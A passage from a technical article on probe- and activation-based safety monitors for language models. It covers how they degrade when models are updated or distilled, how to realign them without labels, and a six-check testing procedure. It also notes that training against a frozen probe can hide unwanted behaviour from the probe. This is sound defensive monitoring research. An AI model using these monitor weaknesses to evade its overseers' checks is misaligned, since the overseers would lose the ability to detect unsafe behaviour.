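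Rotation also weakens the match. In the earlier example with two unsafe references in 4,096 dimensions, if an update rotates the shared unsafe signal by 35 degrees into a previously unused direction, the expected cosine falls from 0.069 to 0.057. AUROC hardly changes, from 0.999 to 0.995, but recall at the threshold of 0.047 falls from about 93% to about 73%.

Tsatsos measured rotations of this size in eight models derived from four base models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. When Tsatsos applied the base models' probes to the derived models, AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. But the probes' scores shifted, so an unchanged threshold gave different results. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base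 models, and 38% to 68% on the derived models made by distillation (training on a stronger model's output).

The results are closer to Duan's than they first appear. Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest, and only 7.9% of their cells had a large drop. The probes for personal information were much more fragile, with large drops in 57% of their cells, and they accounted for nearly half of all large drops.

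*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model directly against a frozen probe can lower the probe's score while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### Realigning a monitor without labels

Most of the lost performance is recoverable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the unchanged probe. In a smaller set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by a lenient criterion, which required regaining only half the lost AUROC. The personal-information probes recovered much more than half. Their AUROC was 0.855 before the update, fell by 0.13 to 0.15, and returned to 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment.

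This repair requires the old model or its saved activations for the same prompts. The published recovery figures are AUROC values, so an operator would still need to check recall at the threshold in use.

A repair that closely matches activations on ordinary text may still not work. Alpman and Altun moved probes between unrelated models by fitting a map on 600 unlabelled sentences. More flexible maps reproduced the target activations better than a simple rotation did, but they gave the probes a lower median AUROC, 0.81 to 0.85 compared with 0.88 for the rotation. The flexible maps had shrunk directions that vary little in ordinary text, including some that carried the signal the probes needed.

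### A test procedure

These results suggest six checks for a monitor based on activations or gradients. The checks need ordinary inputs from the service and unsafe cases labelled by type, none of which the designer used to build the monitor.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unrelated inputs, grouped by length, language and topic | A threshold that causes too many false alarms, or scores that depend on length or language | Misses |
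| Effective dimension | Whether a small similarity can stand out from chance | Whether unsafe inputs have that similarity |
| How often each reference is a best match | Hubs, unused references and unguarded categories | Misses unrelated to competition between references |
| Recall for each type of unsafe case at the same false-positive rate | Types that the monitor misses despite a good average | Misses on types absent from the test set |
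| Misses shared between metrics | Whether another metric would catch the missed cases | Why every metric misses a case |
| Known unsafe cases replayed after every update | Outdated references or thresholds | Misses on new types of unsafe case |

Gao gives a minimum number of safe cases for the first check. If the designer sets the threshold at the highest of $n$ independent safe scores, the probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is at most $0.95^n$. That bound first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. For a 1% rate, the same confidence requires 299 cases. Ten turns from one conversation do not count as ten independent cases. Because traffic changes, the operator should repeat the check on recent inputs.

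Small samples also make the estimated effective dimension too low. If the variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, the covariance matrix of 1,000 vectors gives an effective dimension of about 800 instead of 4,096. A better estimate is 1 divided by the average squared cosine over many pairs of different centred vectors. The designer can then compare the spread of the monitor's scores with $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. A much wider spread suggests that the reference lies along a dominant direction.

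The designer should count how often each stored example is the best match, separately for safe inputs and for each type of unsafe input, so that safe hubs are easy to identify. For a monitor with a single averaged reference, such as GradSafe, the designer could instead remove one stored example at a time and measure how recall changes for each type of unsafe input.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how to measure recall by type in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They report separate error rates for four kinds of harmless traffic and five kinds of attack, and keep some kinds out of the training data. This showed that existing types of probe trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. A designer should also test the monitor on harmless prompts that copy the phrasing of unsafe ones, and on unsafe prompts with unfamiliar phrasing, to find out whether it relies on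 wording. Small groups give imprecise results. For example, a monitor that catches none of 38 unsafe cases could still have a true recall of up to about 8%.

To compare misses, the designer should run each metric at the same false-positive rate. Suppose two metrics each miss 30% of unsafe cases. If their misses are independent, 9% of unsafe cases will get past both, but if 28% get past both, the second metric adds almost nothing. Flagging a case when either metric flags it can also double the false-positive rate. The designer should also include a monitor that reads the model's replies in the comparison. If it catches cases that all the prompt-based metrics miss, the unsafe content was probably absent from the prompt.

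For the replay, the operator needs the original text of each case, because vectors saved from the old model would not show the effect of the update. The first run should use the old threshold. If recall has fallen but AUROC has not, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has fallen, the monitor needs realignment or new references. Some cases also need new labels. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, where the label records whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On prompts where the user's stated view contradicted the model's answer, 98% of the loss for one kind of probe came from differences in how the two models behaved, which made the old labels wrong for the new model.
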